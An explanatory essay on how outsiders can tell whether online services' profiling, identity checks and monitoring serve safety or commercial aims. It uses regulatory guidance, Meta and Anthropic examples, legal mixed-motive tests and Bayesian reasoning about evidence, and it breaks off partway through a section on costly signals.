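# How outsiders can tell safety measures from commercial ones that use the same mechanism

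## How the same checks can serve safety and revenue

Online services build profiles of their users, check who they are and monitor what they do. Companies usually present these practices as safety measures, whose stated purpose is to prevent harm to users or other people. The same practices can also bring in revenue, cut costs or hold back competitors. Users, journalists, researchers and regulators often want to know which aim explains a particular check, but they generally have to work it out without access to the company's internal systems and documents.

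Suppose a new video and messaging app asks everyone who signs up for a mobile phone number, a date of birth and permission to analyse activity on the account. Each request is labelled "for your safety", which may well be true. A phone number makes it harder to open five hundred fake accounts, a date of birth helps the app keep adult strangers out of children's inboxes, and activity analysis can pick out an account that sends one link to thousands of people. But the sign-up screen would look the same if the app wanted the data for commercial reasons. The phone number also lets an advertiser match the user against its own customer list, the date of birth makes an ad slot worth more to anyone selling to that age group, and the activity log helps the product team decide what to build next.

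A shared mechanism is a technique that can serve both safety and revenue without looking any different. Whether phone checks exist for safety or for money depends on the deployment, meaning one company's use of a mechanism in one product, with its particular settings, data flows and exemptions. The table shows the mechanisms behind the app's requests.

| Mechanism | Data that goes in | What the company computes | Harm it can prevent | How the same output earns or saves money |
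|---|---|---|---|---|
| User profiling | Posts, sign-up details, contacts, clicks | A score or category for each user | Grooming, fraud, spam, bullying | Ad targeting, recommendations, tailored offers |
| Identity checks | Phone number, identity document, selfie, date of birth | Whether the user is one real person, and how old | Impersonation, bulk fake accounts, minors' access to adult services | Age-targeted ads, fewer duplicate accounts, fuller customer records |
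| Monitoring | Conversations, device and network identifiers, logs | Alerts on single events, patterns across many accounts | Account theft, coordinated abuse | Product insight, fewer shared accounts, enforcement of price tiers |

### User profiling

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has written guidance for companies that profile users for safety reasons. The ICO's *What are profiling tools and what personal information processing do they involve?* starts from the legal definition of profiling, which is any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests, reliability, behaviour or movements. The definition applies whatever the purpose, so it covers both a grooming detector and an ad-targeting model.

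The guidance divides the process into four stages. First, the company collects what users post, what they entered at registration and what the service observes about them, such as the groups they join and the friend requests they send. This data often includes information about other people, such as the user's contacts. Second, the company analyzes the data using either a machine learning model trained on earlier data or fixed rules, such as flagging anyone whom strangers repeatedly block or ignore. Third, the analysis produces a prediction or score, such as the likelihood that an account is a bot. Fourth, the company acts on that result, perhaps by banning the user, blocking a feature, reducing the user's visibility or issuing a warning.

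There is a serious safety case for profiling users. The ICO found that services may use it when analysing content alone is not enough to detect a harm. For example, an adult could befriend forty children in a week without writing anything objectionable.

Safety and commercial systems can use the same data. A companion page, the ICO's *How do we define our purposes for profiling and ensure data minimisation?*, gives the example of a social media service that uses the same likes, shares and comments to remove bots and to recommend content. The service may do so if it tells users clearly about both purposes and has a lawful basis for each. A service that tells users their data is for safety and then uses it for advertising breaks the law. The lawful and unlawful services could look identical to a user, because both could collect the same data and remove the same bots.

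How long a profile is kept also matters. Some tools assess a person once, such as at login, while others keep a score and update it with new activity. Both count as profiling, but an ongoing profile is much more useful to a marketing team, which can use it to choose ads or identify people likely to pay for a higher tier.

### Identity checks

Identity verification means establishing who a user is, usually from a government document and a live selfie. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides the process into three steps. Resolution singles out one person among the people the service deals with, using details like name, date of birth, address and a government identifier. Validation confirms that the documents and details are genuine and accurate. Verification confirms that the person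 presenting the document is its rightful owner, for example by comparing their face with the photograph. Together, the steps counter bulk sign-ups by bots, forged documents, invented identities and identity theft.

Resolution can serve both safety and revenue. A company that knows two accounts belong to one person can stop a banned fraudster from coming back, but it can also refuse a second free trial or merge two sparse customer records into a fuller one. The American standard leaves room for such commercial uses. Temoshok and colleagues write that identity providers "may have various business purposes" for the data. After a privacy risk assessment, providers may request details that the identity check does not need but that support other business processes. If such a use requires the user's consent, the provider may not make consent a condition of the identity service.

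A phone number is a much weaker check. The service texts a code to the number, which is meant to confirm that a human is setting up the account, but an underground market sells ways around it. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of one fake verification in the year to July 2025 was $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo ID rules apply. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. The check therefore gives some protection, though it is weak in some countries. An honest user's number is still a stable way to recognise that person across databases, and Facebook and Twitter have both used security phone numbers for advertising.

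Age assurance, which covers any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, is a narrower task than identity verification. BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. Age assurance systems. Framework* (2025), the British edition of an international standard, does not require full identity verification in every case. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025), which advise online platforms that minors can use, distinguish three methods: self-declaration, where users state their age; age estimation, which gives an approximate answer; and age verification, which relies on documents or other verified sources. The Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial treats age inference as a separate method, which involves deducing a user's age from facts such as school enrolment, financial transactions or how someone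 uses a service.

Age checks can keep minors away from gambling and pornography, and keep adults from posing as children. Advertisers also pay to know people's ages. When Instagram started asking new users for a birthdate in December 2019, it said the information would help keep young people safer. According to NPR's *Instagram now requires users to provide their age* (2019), the company would also use the dates for targeted ads and expected age targeting to become more accurate, though it told NPR that "this isn't the reason we made these changes". The ad targeting also had a protective use, since Instagram said it would stop showing alcohol and tobacco ads to people under the legal age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presents age prediction in ChatGPT as a teen safeguard, and its *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the same prediction helps decide which accounts see ads.

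### Monitoring

Profiling produces a judgement about a person. Monitoring tracks activity on a service and may produce findings about a single event or a pattern across thousands of accounts.

One well-documented example is Clio, a system at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model first extracts attributes such as the topic from each conversation. The system then groups similar conversations, discards groups that come from too few accounts, and has a model write a title and summary for each remaining group, leaving out private details. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group that still reveals private information. Analysts can see the groups without having to read the raw conversations. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, so a company can afford to do this often.

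Tamkin and colleagues openly describe using Clio for both purposes. On the safety side, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. Coordination between accounts can reveal this kind of abuse even when each conversation looks harmless. On the commercial side, an analysis of one million conversations showed that web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of use, and a comparison across languages examined how different linguistic communities use the product. The paper presents such findings mainly as public knowledge about the effects of AI, but they are also information that a company would otherwise pay market researchers to gather.

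Netflix's household check is at the commercial end of the range. Netflix tells customers that it defines a household by internet address, device identifiers and account activity, and that people outside it need their own account or an extra member slot, which the account owner has to buy. The help page that defines the household also explains how to check for unfamiliar devices and sign them out. The same signals can reveal both a thief using a stolen password and a cousin using a shared one. Netflix is open about its rule against sharing, so outsiders have little to uncover. Another company could run the same check and describe it only as protection against stolen passwords.

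### Revenue, costs and competitors

Critics who call a safety measure commercial may have any of several commercial interests in mind, and each interest depends on different features of the deployment.

New revenue is the most familiar commercial benefit of these checks. A check produces it when its output reaches the systems that sell ads, set prices or make offers, or when the check itself prompts people to pay, as at Netflix. In the first case, data has to go from the safety team to another part of the company.

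A check can lower a company's costs without the data being moved elsewhere. Every free conversation with an AI model uses computing power, so Anthropic presumably saved money when it banned the spam network, and the ban also spared the web some spam. Much fraud prevention similarly benefits both the company and the public. An outsider who shows that a check saved a company money has therefore shown very little about whether safety was a pretext, that is, a stated reason that does not explain the conduct.

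A third possible gain is weaker competitors, even if the company makes no sale and saves no money. Suppose the invented app bars all automated access to stop bots from harvesting profiles. The ban also blocks a rival's tool that would let users move their contacts and posts elsewhere. Reputation scores and verified status can also hold back rivals, because a user with five years of good standing starts from nothing on another service. Monitoring also gives a company knowledge that its rivals lack. Tamkin and colleagues list competitive pressure among the reasons AI providers do not publish usage data, which could reveal information about their user bases to competitors.

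The interests can also conflict. A strict identity check cuts fraud losses but turns away some people who would have signed up and seen ads. A company may accept that lost ad revenue because it expects a larger gain elsewhere, so a claim that a check costs the company money needs as much scrutiny as a claim that it makes money.

### Legal exposure

Some measures exist mainly because a company fears a lawsuit, a fine or a new statute, which is a separate motive from safety or revenue. Instagram's birthdate rule could address that fear as well as protect young users and help advertisers. The Express Tribune's *Instagram to collect ages in leap for youth safety, alcohol ads* said the change could help stave off costly child safety and privacy regulation.

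Legal pressure on social media companies has grown since. *Social media companies are fighting the 'age verification trap'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Meta was on trial over claims that it deliberately made its platforms addictive to children, an Australian ban on social media accounts for under-16s was in force, and lawmakers in 32 US states had introduced age verification legislation. A company under this pressure has reason to install an age check even if it cares little about teenagers and expects no advertising gain. It also has reason to build whatever will satisfy a court or regulator, which may protect children well or may be only a formality.

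The law also affects how much revenue an age check brings in. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may not show ads based on profiling to users it knows with reasonable certainty to be minors, so collecting a birthdate can reduce advertising revenue as well as increase it. The European Commission treats age data that a platform already holds for other purposes, such as registration, as a reason it should know that minors use its service. The same article of the Act requires platforms to protect minors but does not oblige them to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. A platform's claim that the law requires it to ask users' ages therefore needs checking against the particular law.

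In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has said it will be lenient about children's data that companies collect without parental consent, if they use it only to verify age. That gives companies a legal reason to keep the data out of their advertising systems. Storing the data also creates liability. Gioino reports that a breach at 5CA, a vendor for the chat platform Discord, exposed more than 70,000 government IDs. Concern about legal liability can therefore lead a company both to collect documents and to delete them quickly.

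### What outsiders see

An outsider who opens the invented app can see whether the phone number is compulsory and when the request for it appears. The privacy policy lists the purposes of collecting data, the categories of recipients and often how long the data is kept. A researcher who records network traffic on their own device can see which servers the app contacts and sometimes what it sends them. The price list shows whether paying customers face the same checks as everyone else.

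Privacy policies are especially worth reading. Biometric Update's *How we talk when we talk about age assurance* recounts how a Reddit user combed through a privacy policy related to Discord's use of Persona, its age-check supplier, and published criticism that eventually led Discord to drop Persona. Companies sometimes publish much more than a policy. Anthropic had published the design of its monitoring, so *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside paper about extracting private information from systems like Clio, can describe each stage, including the five-point scale a model uses to grade each summary for privacy.

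Outsiders can see little of what happens after data reaches the company's servers. The ICO calls safety profiling "behind the scenes" processing and warns that users may not know its extent. Outsiders cannot normally see whether one internal database draws on another, because a transfer between the company's own servers never passes through the user's phone. They cannot confirm that the company deleted a document on the promised day. They also cannot read the emails and meeting notes in which managers weighed their reasons, so nobody outside Instagram could check its statement that ad targeting was not the reason for its birthdate rule. In the invented app, a researcher could watch the phone number leave the handset for the company's server but could not tell whether a program copied it into the advertising database that night.

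## What it means to say a motive drives a measure

A critic of the invented video and messaging app might say its owner "really" collects phone numbers for advertising. That could mean managers had advertising in mind when they approved the phone-number check, that the numbers now feed the ad system, or just that advertisers benefit. These claims need different evidence, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

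### Motive, stated purpose, function and effect

A motive is a consideration that leads a company to adopt or keep a measure. The stated purpose is the reason the company gives in public. The function of a measure is what it does inside the company, which depends on how engineers set it up and which teams use its output. Its effects are all its results, including those nobody wanted.

A measure adopted for profit can also protect people. An app might check for returning users only so that it can refuse them a second free trial, but the same check keeps out a banned harasser who tries to rejoin.

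A sincere measure can also fail. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, gives the example of the catalytic converters fitted to American cars to reduce emissions. They worked properly only with unleaded petrol, which cost more. Drivers who wanted to save money used leaded petrol, which ruined the converters. Yandle argues that even slight changes to engines would have kept emissions lower.

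The function of a check can change while its stated purpose stays the same. If the app's advertising team gets access to the phone numbers two years after launch, the check also starts to serve advertising, though nobody had that in mind when it was introduced. The motive for keeping a check may therefore differ from the motive for introducing it, so a critic has to say which decision the claim is about.

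### The but-for test

The but-for test checks whether a measure, or one feature of it, would exist without a given motive. The U.S. Supreme Court's main opinion in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a sex discrimination case, describes the test as assuming that the factor was present, then asking whether events would have gone the same way without it.

When a safety measure also has commercial benefits, the test has to be run twice, removing one benefit each time. The first question is whether the app would still ask for phone numbers if it could never earn anything from them. The second is whether it would still ask if the numbers did earn money but fake verifications were so cheap that the check stopped no bots.

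Arithmetic shows why both questions are necessary. Let *s* be the value the company places on the protection, *r* its commercial gain from the measure, and *c* the cost of the measure, including the sign-ups it deters. The company adopts the measure if *s* + *r* > *c*. Without the commercial gain, it would do so only if *s* > *c*, and without the safety benefit, only if *r* > *c*. The table uses made-up values with *c* = 10.

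| Case | *s* | *r* | Without the revenue | Without the safety benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-driven | 12 | 3 | Measure stays | Measure goes |
| Revenue-driven | 3 | 12 | Measure goes | Measure stays |
| Both needed | 6 | 6 | Measure goes | Measure goes |
| Either enough | 12 | 12 | Measure stays | Measure stays |

Note that *s* stands for how much the company values the protection, which may be far less than the protection is worth to users.

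Safety is a pretext only in the revenue-driven case. Where the company needed both motives, the safety reason was genuine and contributed to the decision. For example, a safety team might get money for a new detection tool only after showing that the tool would also bring in customers. The public should still know about the commercial motive, because the company may drop the tool if it stops bringing in income.

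If either motive alone would have led a company to adopt a measure, the but-for test counts neither as a cause, because the company would have adopted the measure without that motive. The measure then seems to have no explanation. *Price Waterhouse* discusses the same problem using two physical forces that push an object, each strong enough to move it alone, and rejects the conclusion that neither force caused the movement. By the same reasoning, a company that would have acted for either reason alone acted for both, and an explanation that mentions only safety is true but incomplete.

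A company might keep a check even without the safety motive, and also even without the revenue motive. It may have the check mainly because it fears a fine. The test is whether it would keep the check if both motives were absent at once. If so, it must have some further reason for it.

Protection can also be profitable, which makes motives harder to separate. In an interview with Money.pl, *Meta tłumaczy się ze scamu* (October 2026), Meta argued that fighting scams makes business sense for it. If people leave a service full of scams, removing the safety benefit also removes the revenue, so the two motives can no longer be separated. Such a company has a commercial reason to make its protection work, whereas a company that wants phone numbers for ad matching does not, because the numbers are just as useful to advertisers when the check stops nobody. Anyone alleging a commercial motive should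 therefore specify where the money comes from.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Many measures have both sincere and self-interested supporters. Yandle noticed this pattern in the late 1970s while reviewing proposed regulations for the US government. He expected businesses to oppose costly rules, but some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

His explanation is named after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Regulators liked the laws because they were easy to administer.

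*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) describes what each side contributes. Baptists make a public moral argument for the rule and monitor its enforcement. Bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. Yandle holds that neither contribution is enough alone, which makes these rules examples of the both-needed case.

Something similar can happen inside a company. The app's safety team gives the company a reason it can announce, and the growth team helps get the project funded. The parallel is loose, since Yandle was writing about coalitions behind laws, and a chief executive can approve a phone check without one. But it does explain how safety staff can sincerely defend a measure that was funded for other reasons, which makes their sincerity weak evidence of why the company funded it.

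The fact that someone profits from a measure doesn't show that its stated purpose is a pretext either. In Yandle's example, court decisions and regulations in the early 1990s closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices soared and its profit for one quarter rose 81% to $86.6 million. The company had also employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. None of this shows that the judges would have ruled differently if Weyerhaeuser had stood to lose money, or that the owls needed less protection. Yandle remarks that bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere once one knows the theory, so finding them behind a rule isn't enough to show that the rule is a pretext.

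### Testing each feature separately

Yandle's more useful observation is that bootleggers care about the details of a rule. They wanted to ban legal Sunday sales, but a ban on Sunday drinking, which some Baptists might have preferred, would have ruined their business.

The US Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes pollutants from exhaust gas, even if the plant burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did interests tied to high-sulphur coal from the eastern states, which competed with cleaner coal from the west. Concern about air quality easily explains a limit on pollution, but it explains much less well why a plant burning clean coal had to buy the same equipment as one burning dirty coal, which removed much of the advantage of buying clean coal.

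The same approach works on the invented app. Asked about the whole phone check, an honest manager could say that the app would have it even without advertising, because it needs some defence against fake accounts. That answer settles very little. The check has several features, and each could have a different explanation:

- The app texts a code to every new user, which makes bulk sign-ups more expensive.
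- It keeps the number after the user has entered the code, which helps it recognise banned users and also builds a customer record.
- It matches numbers against advertisers' customer lists, which stops no bots.

Without the advertising revenue, the company would probably keep using the code, but it would stop the matching. Keeping the number could fit any of the four cases. The company can therefore be right about the code while its critics are right about the matching. A regulator could also ban the matching without removing the protection the code provides.

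A single feature can serve both a safety motive and a commercial one. A Reuters report in Gulf Times describes internal Meta documents about scam advertising. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. It charged likely scammers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. The higher prices may well deter some scammers, and they also earn Meta more from those who pay them.

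Splitting a measure into features can also mislead when one feature pays for another. If the app can afford its phone check only because of the income from ad matching, a ban on the matching ends the check too. And a feature may have no interesting motive, for example if an engineer left a default setting in place and nobody looked at it again.

### Whether a company can have a motive

The but-for test treats "the company" as something that has reasons. One objection is that this makes no sense:

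1. A motive is a state of mind that leads someone to act.
2. Only individual people have minds.
3. Many individuals shape a deployment, and their motives differ.
4. Nothing makes one of those motives the company's own.
5. Claims about the company's motive are therefore neither true nor false, or are loose talk about particular employees.

The premise about individual minds has a long history. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports that the philosopher H. D. Lewis argued, shortly after the Second World War, that respecting individual dignity requires accepting that only individuals act and answer for their actions. In his view, saying that a group acts is at most shorthand for what its members do.

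In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent without mentioning consciousness. By their definition, an agent has representational states, which register how things are, and motivational states, which specify how things should be. It can process these states and act when the world fails to match what it is aiming for. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) quotes the definition and notes that List and Pettit's standard example is a simple robot. A company that tracks fraud rates, sets a target and changes its checks when fraud exceeds the target would seem to qualify as an agent.

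According to a review by Champagne (2012), List and Pettit think that whether a group is an agent depends a lot on how it combines its members' attitudes and actions. A voting puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows why. Suppose three executives agree that safety justifies the phone check only if the check stops bots and bots do serious harm. The head of safety believes both, the finance chief doubts only that bots do serious harm, and the product chief doubts only that the check stops them. A majority accepts each condition, but only the head of safety concludes that safety justifies the check.

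The executives reject the safety case if they vote on the conclusion, but accept it if they vote on the two points and follow the logic, even though two of the three do not believe it. The company's position depends on its voting procedure, so counting its managers' private opinions will not reveal it. List concludes in *Group agency and social ontology* that good social science often has to attribute intentional states to groups, but maintains that group agency depends on individuals.

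Opponents of group agency reply that the procedure gives people a reason to vote dishonestly. A finance chief who does not want the check could defeat it by voting that it fails to stop bots. The company's official view would then be the result of a tactical vote, and an observer would have to look at the individuals to understand it. Anyone reading meeting minutes faces the same difficulty, because a commercial team could endorse a safety argument that it does not believe.

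An outsider can accept the objection that people at a company don't all share one motive and still use the but-for test. The test requires only a decision process that would have produced a different result under different conditions. Fortune (2025) describes how, when enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact". The enforcement staff may have cared only about victims, but if a growth team's objection could stop the shutdown, revenue still influenced the company's decision. The claim that a feature exists because its approval depended on revenue therefore doesn't require everyone at the company to share a motive.

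### Whether only effects matter

Another objection is that companies do have motives, but nobody should care about them. We judge a measure to decide whether to use, ban or change it, and people gain or lose from its effects. A grooming detector built to please advertisers protects a child as well as an identical one built out of concern. Effects are also easier to observe than motives. On this view, outsiders should measure the effects and ignore the motives.

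This argument is correct for a measure that will never change and whose effects everybody can see. But a company can change a check overnight, and outsiders often see only the effects it lets them see. SiliconANGLE (2026), summarising Reuters' reporting, says that Meta cleaned up its searchable library of ads when Japanese authorities were considering identity checks for advertisers, and Japan did not impose the checks. Meta then created what internal documents called a "global playbook" for hiding fake ads and used it in other markets, including the US and Europe. A regulator who measured effects by counting scam ads in the library would have got the wrong answer.

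The usual argument for considering motives is that they predict what a company will do when safety and revenue diverge. If the app built its phone check to stop bots, we would expect it to improve the check when bots get around it, even if advertisers gain nothing. If it built the check for ad matching, it would have no reason to pay for an improvement that doesn't help advertisers.

Verifying every advertiser's identity is a good test of Meta's motives because it would protect users at the company's expense. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta's own analysis found that this would probably reduce fake ads significantly. It would also cost about $2 billion and reduce revenue by up to 4.8%. Carrier Management (2025), which also carried the Reuters findings, describes the company's approach to universal verification as "reactive only".

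The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces reporting that Meta internally projected $16 billion, or about 10% of its 2024 revenue, from ads for scams and banned goods. That implies total revenue of around $160 billion, so a 4.8% loss would be roughly $7.7 billion a year. On these figures, Meta's refusal shows that it valued the extra protection at less than about $10 billion in the first year, but it could still have valued it highly.

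A lower figure in the documents is more revealing. Fortune reports that Meta set a "guardrail" of 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million, as the most it would give up in its crackdown on suspicious ads, while it earned $3.5 billion every six months from ads with "higher legal risk". Brandon Himpfen notes that Meta called the figure a forecast, not a strict limit, and in the Money.pl interview Meta denied that it had restricted spending against suspicious advertisers.

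The case fits the prediction but does not show that knowing the motive improved it. Someone who knew the cost of verification and nothing about Meta's managers could have guessed that the company would hold back. Stronger evidence for the role of motive would be a similar platform that faced a similar cost and paid it. Motives also change when managers do, so a prediction based on one executive's sincerity may fail once that executive leaves. Rules about who has to approve a decision are a better guide because they also apply to the next manager.

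A company that accepts a loss gives much clearer evidence. If it adopts a check that reduces its revenue, with no fine or lawsuit in prospect, it must value the protection at more than the whole cost. That inference doesn't hold under legal pressure. *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Abdullahi, 4 December 2026) reported preliminary findings against Meta, in which the EU called for better advertiser verification. Meta could be fined up to 6% of its turnover, according to *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook* (Markovic, 2026). If Meta now verifies every advertiser in Europe, users may be much safer, but outsiders will learn little from the decision about how much the company cares about users.

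### How courts infer purpose

Judges regularly have to decide why an organisation did something, and they have ways to decide without a confession. American employment law is a useful comparison because it deals directly with mixed motives. The comparison applies only to the reasoning, since making money, unlike sex discrimination, is a lawful motive.

This section starts with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). An Ohio school board had refused to renew Doyle's teaching contract. In a letter, the superintendent gave two specific reasons: Doyle had told a radio station about a dress code for teachers, and he had made obscene gestures at students. The Constitution protected the call to the station but not the gestures. A lower court ordered the board to rehire Doyle because the call had played a "substantial part" in the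 board's decision.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that rule because it could leave a bad teacher better off for having made a protected call. The Court instead set out a two-step test that did not require proof of what each board member was thinking. Doyle first had to show that the call was a motivating factor. The board could then defend itself by showing that, more likely than not, it would have made the same decision without the call.

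If advertising takes the place of the protected call, the two steps distinguish the cases in the table. Once a critic has shown that advertising played a part, the company has to show that safety alone would have been enough. It can show this in the case where either motive was enough, but not in the case where both were needed. The rule also places this second burden on the company, which has the records.

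In *Price Waterhouse*, an accounting firm had put Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partnership on hold. The trial judge found that the firm's complaints about her interpersonal skills were genuine, but that sex stereotypes had also influenced the evaluation. One partner had recommended "a course at charm school". Four justices, in the main opinion, wrote that it makes no sense to look for "the true reason" when a decision had both lawful and unlawful ones. They called a reason motivating if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision, would have included it in a truthful answer.

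The four justices inferred the motive from how the firm reached its decision. The firm had asked partners for comments, some of which reflected stereotypes. Its Policy Board relied on the comments, and the firm did nothing to disown the stereotyped ones. The justices also said that an employer could not defend a decision with a good reason that had not motivated it at the time. Similarly, if a company first mentions fraud prevention after a journalist has discovered its ad matching, fraud prevention may justify the feature without being the reason the company built it.

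Under the U.S. Supreme Court's main opinion, employers had to produce some objective evidence in most cases. Justice Byron White, writing separately, thought this requirement was too strict. Congress changed the rule for sex discrimination in 1991. An employee who proves that sex was a motivating factor has now established a violation, and the same-decision defence only limits what the court can order.

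Trade law relies more on the design of a measure. In *Japan – Alcoholic Beverages II* (1996), the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled on Japan's taxes on spirits. Japan taxed shochu, a spirit made mostly in Japan, less than imported drinks such as whisky and brandy. The taxes would break the relevant rule if the drinks competed with one another, the difference in tax was more than trivial, and Japan applied the taxes "so as to afford protection to domestic production".

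On this last part, the Appellate Body held that a panel could usually discern a protective application from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure". The panel did not have to sort through legislators' many possible reasons, because intent was not the question. The size of the tax difference could be evidence, and was sometimes enough by itself. But the Appellate Body criticised the lower panel for treating any non-trivial difference as proof of protection, because other facts could matter too. Japan lost the case. Its high import duties had combined with the tax gap to shield shochu from foreign competition.

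The ruling established the taxes' function, or what they were set up to do, but left open the motive, or what Japanese legislators wanted. Likewise, an outsider who discovers that the app sends phone numbers to its ad system has learned something about the function of the check. Establishing the motive takes further evidence, such as evidence that managers approved the connection before launch. Competition authorities face a related problem when a dominant company defends a restriction on rivals as a safety rule.

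Judges in the shochu case also had an advantage over the app's critics, because Japan's tax rates were public and anyone could compare how shochu and whisky were taxed. The app's critics can read its privacy policy and price list, but they have to work out how much more likely those features are under one motive than under another.

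## How much an outward sign can prove

Suppose the invented video and messaging app adds an identity check, and its privacy policy promises never to sell users' data. The promise does not show that the check exists for safety, because a company that wanted the documents for its own ad system could make the same promise and keep it. If nearly every company makes this promise, whatever its motive, the promise does not help outsiders tell safety motives from commercial ones.

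An outward sign is evidence for a motive only if it is more probable under that motive than under the alternative. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if safety explains the check, divided by its probability if revenue does. A ratio above 1 favours safety, one below 1 favours revenue, and 1 favours neither.

Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, point out that only the ratio between a sign's probabilities under two competing explanations matters, not their size. An unusual sign may therefore be no evidence for either explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who argues that a child who rocks back and forth has been abused, because only 3% of non-abused children rock. If 3% of abused children also rock, the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

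A fact with a ratio of 1 can still matter. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a witness saw a murder suspect driving into the town where the killing happened. He would have made the same drive to visit his mother, but the sighting places him in the town. Similarly, a company might collect phone numbers for safety or commercial reasons, but it could not match them against advertisers' lists without collecting them first.

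### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change someone's mind. In its odds form, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of safety divided by the probability of revenue before anyone looks at the sign. The posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards.

Suppose the app's identity check asks for a government document and a selfie, and an outsider wants to know whether the check is safety-driven or revenue-driven, as the but-for test defines those terms. The privacy policy says the company deletes document images within seven days. Researchers with test accounts find no link between the check and the ads users see. The policy describes the purpose vaguely, as "safety, security and improving our services". All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

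| Sign | Probability if safety-driven | Probability if revenue-driven | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| No link to advertising | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Vague purpose wording | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

If the outsider starts with even odds and the signs are independent, the posterior odds are 1 × 3 × 4 × 0.5 = 6. Safety is then six times as probable as revenue, even though the vague wording halved the odds.

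Odds of 6 to 1 between two explanations mean a probability of 6/7, or 86%, but only if there are no other explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the case of Sally Clark, an English mother whom a jury convicted of murdering her two baby sons. Comparing murder with natural death does not give the probability of either, because the babies could have died in some other way.

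In the app's case, the missing explanation could be fear of a fine, which would also give the company a reason to delete documents quickly. Suppose the three signs have probabilities of 60%, 70% and 60% if the company fears a fine, and all three explanations start out equally probable. Fear of a fine then has a probability of 53%, safety 40% and revenue 7%. Safety is still six times as probable as revenue, but it is no longer the most probable explanation.

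The advertising test could also miss a real link, which makes finding nothing weaker evidence that a company is safety-driven. The figures in the table hold only if the researchers would have found any link that existed. If they would miss half of all real links, the probability of finding nothing rises to 90% for a safety-driven company and 60% for a revenue-driven one. The ratio of these probabilities drops from 4 to 1.5, and the posterior odds drop from 6 to 2.25.

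### When signs are not independent

Multiplying the ratios in the table assumes that, for a given motive, one sign does not make another more likely. Short retention and the lack of an advertising link probably violate that assumption. A company that deletes documents after a week has less material to use for advertising, and one cautious privacy lawyer could be responsible for both.

The correct method is to multiply the ratio for short retention by the ratio for the missing advertising link among companies with short retention. Suppose that among those companies, 90% of the safety-driven ones and 45% of the revenue-driven ones have no advertising link. The second ratio is then 2 instead of 4, and the posterior odds are 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. If safety and revenue are the only explanations, the probability of safety drops from 86% to 75%. If companies with short retention never had an advertising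 link, the second sign would add nothing, and the odds would be 1.5.

Courts have treated related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. In a 1964 Los Angeles robbery case, a mathematician multiplied the probabilities of six features of the accused couple and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted them, but California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict, partly because some of the features, such as a beard and a moustache, tend to occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with two security cameras pointing at the same spot. If a lookalike walks past one camera, the other will probably record him too, so the second recording adds little.

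A long list of reassuring features in a privacy policy can look like more evidence than it is. Ten features that all follow from one decision to delete documents quickly should count as roughly one sign.

### Costly safeguards

Promises are usually weak evidence because they are easy to make. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a cost makes a signal informative. In his example, an employer can see how much education applicants have, but not whether they would produce 1 unit of value or 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but each unit costs the more productive workers half as much.

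The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education costs a less productive worker *y\** and a more productive worker *y\**/2. If 1 < *y\** < 2, only the more productive workers gain by getting it. If *y\** is 1.5, for example, the education raises either worker's wage by 1 but costs the less productive worker 1.5 and the more productive worker 0.75.

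The same reasoning applies to a safeguard that costs a company *c*. Let *g*ᵢ be what an insincere company gains by imitating a sincere one, and *g*ₛ what a sincere company gains by adopting the safeguard. It separates the two companies if:

*g*ᵢ < *c* < *g*ₛ

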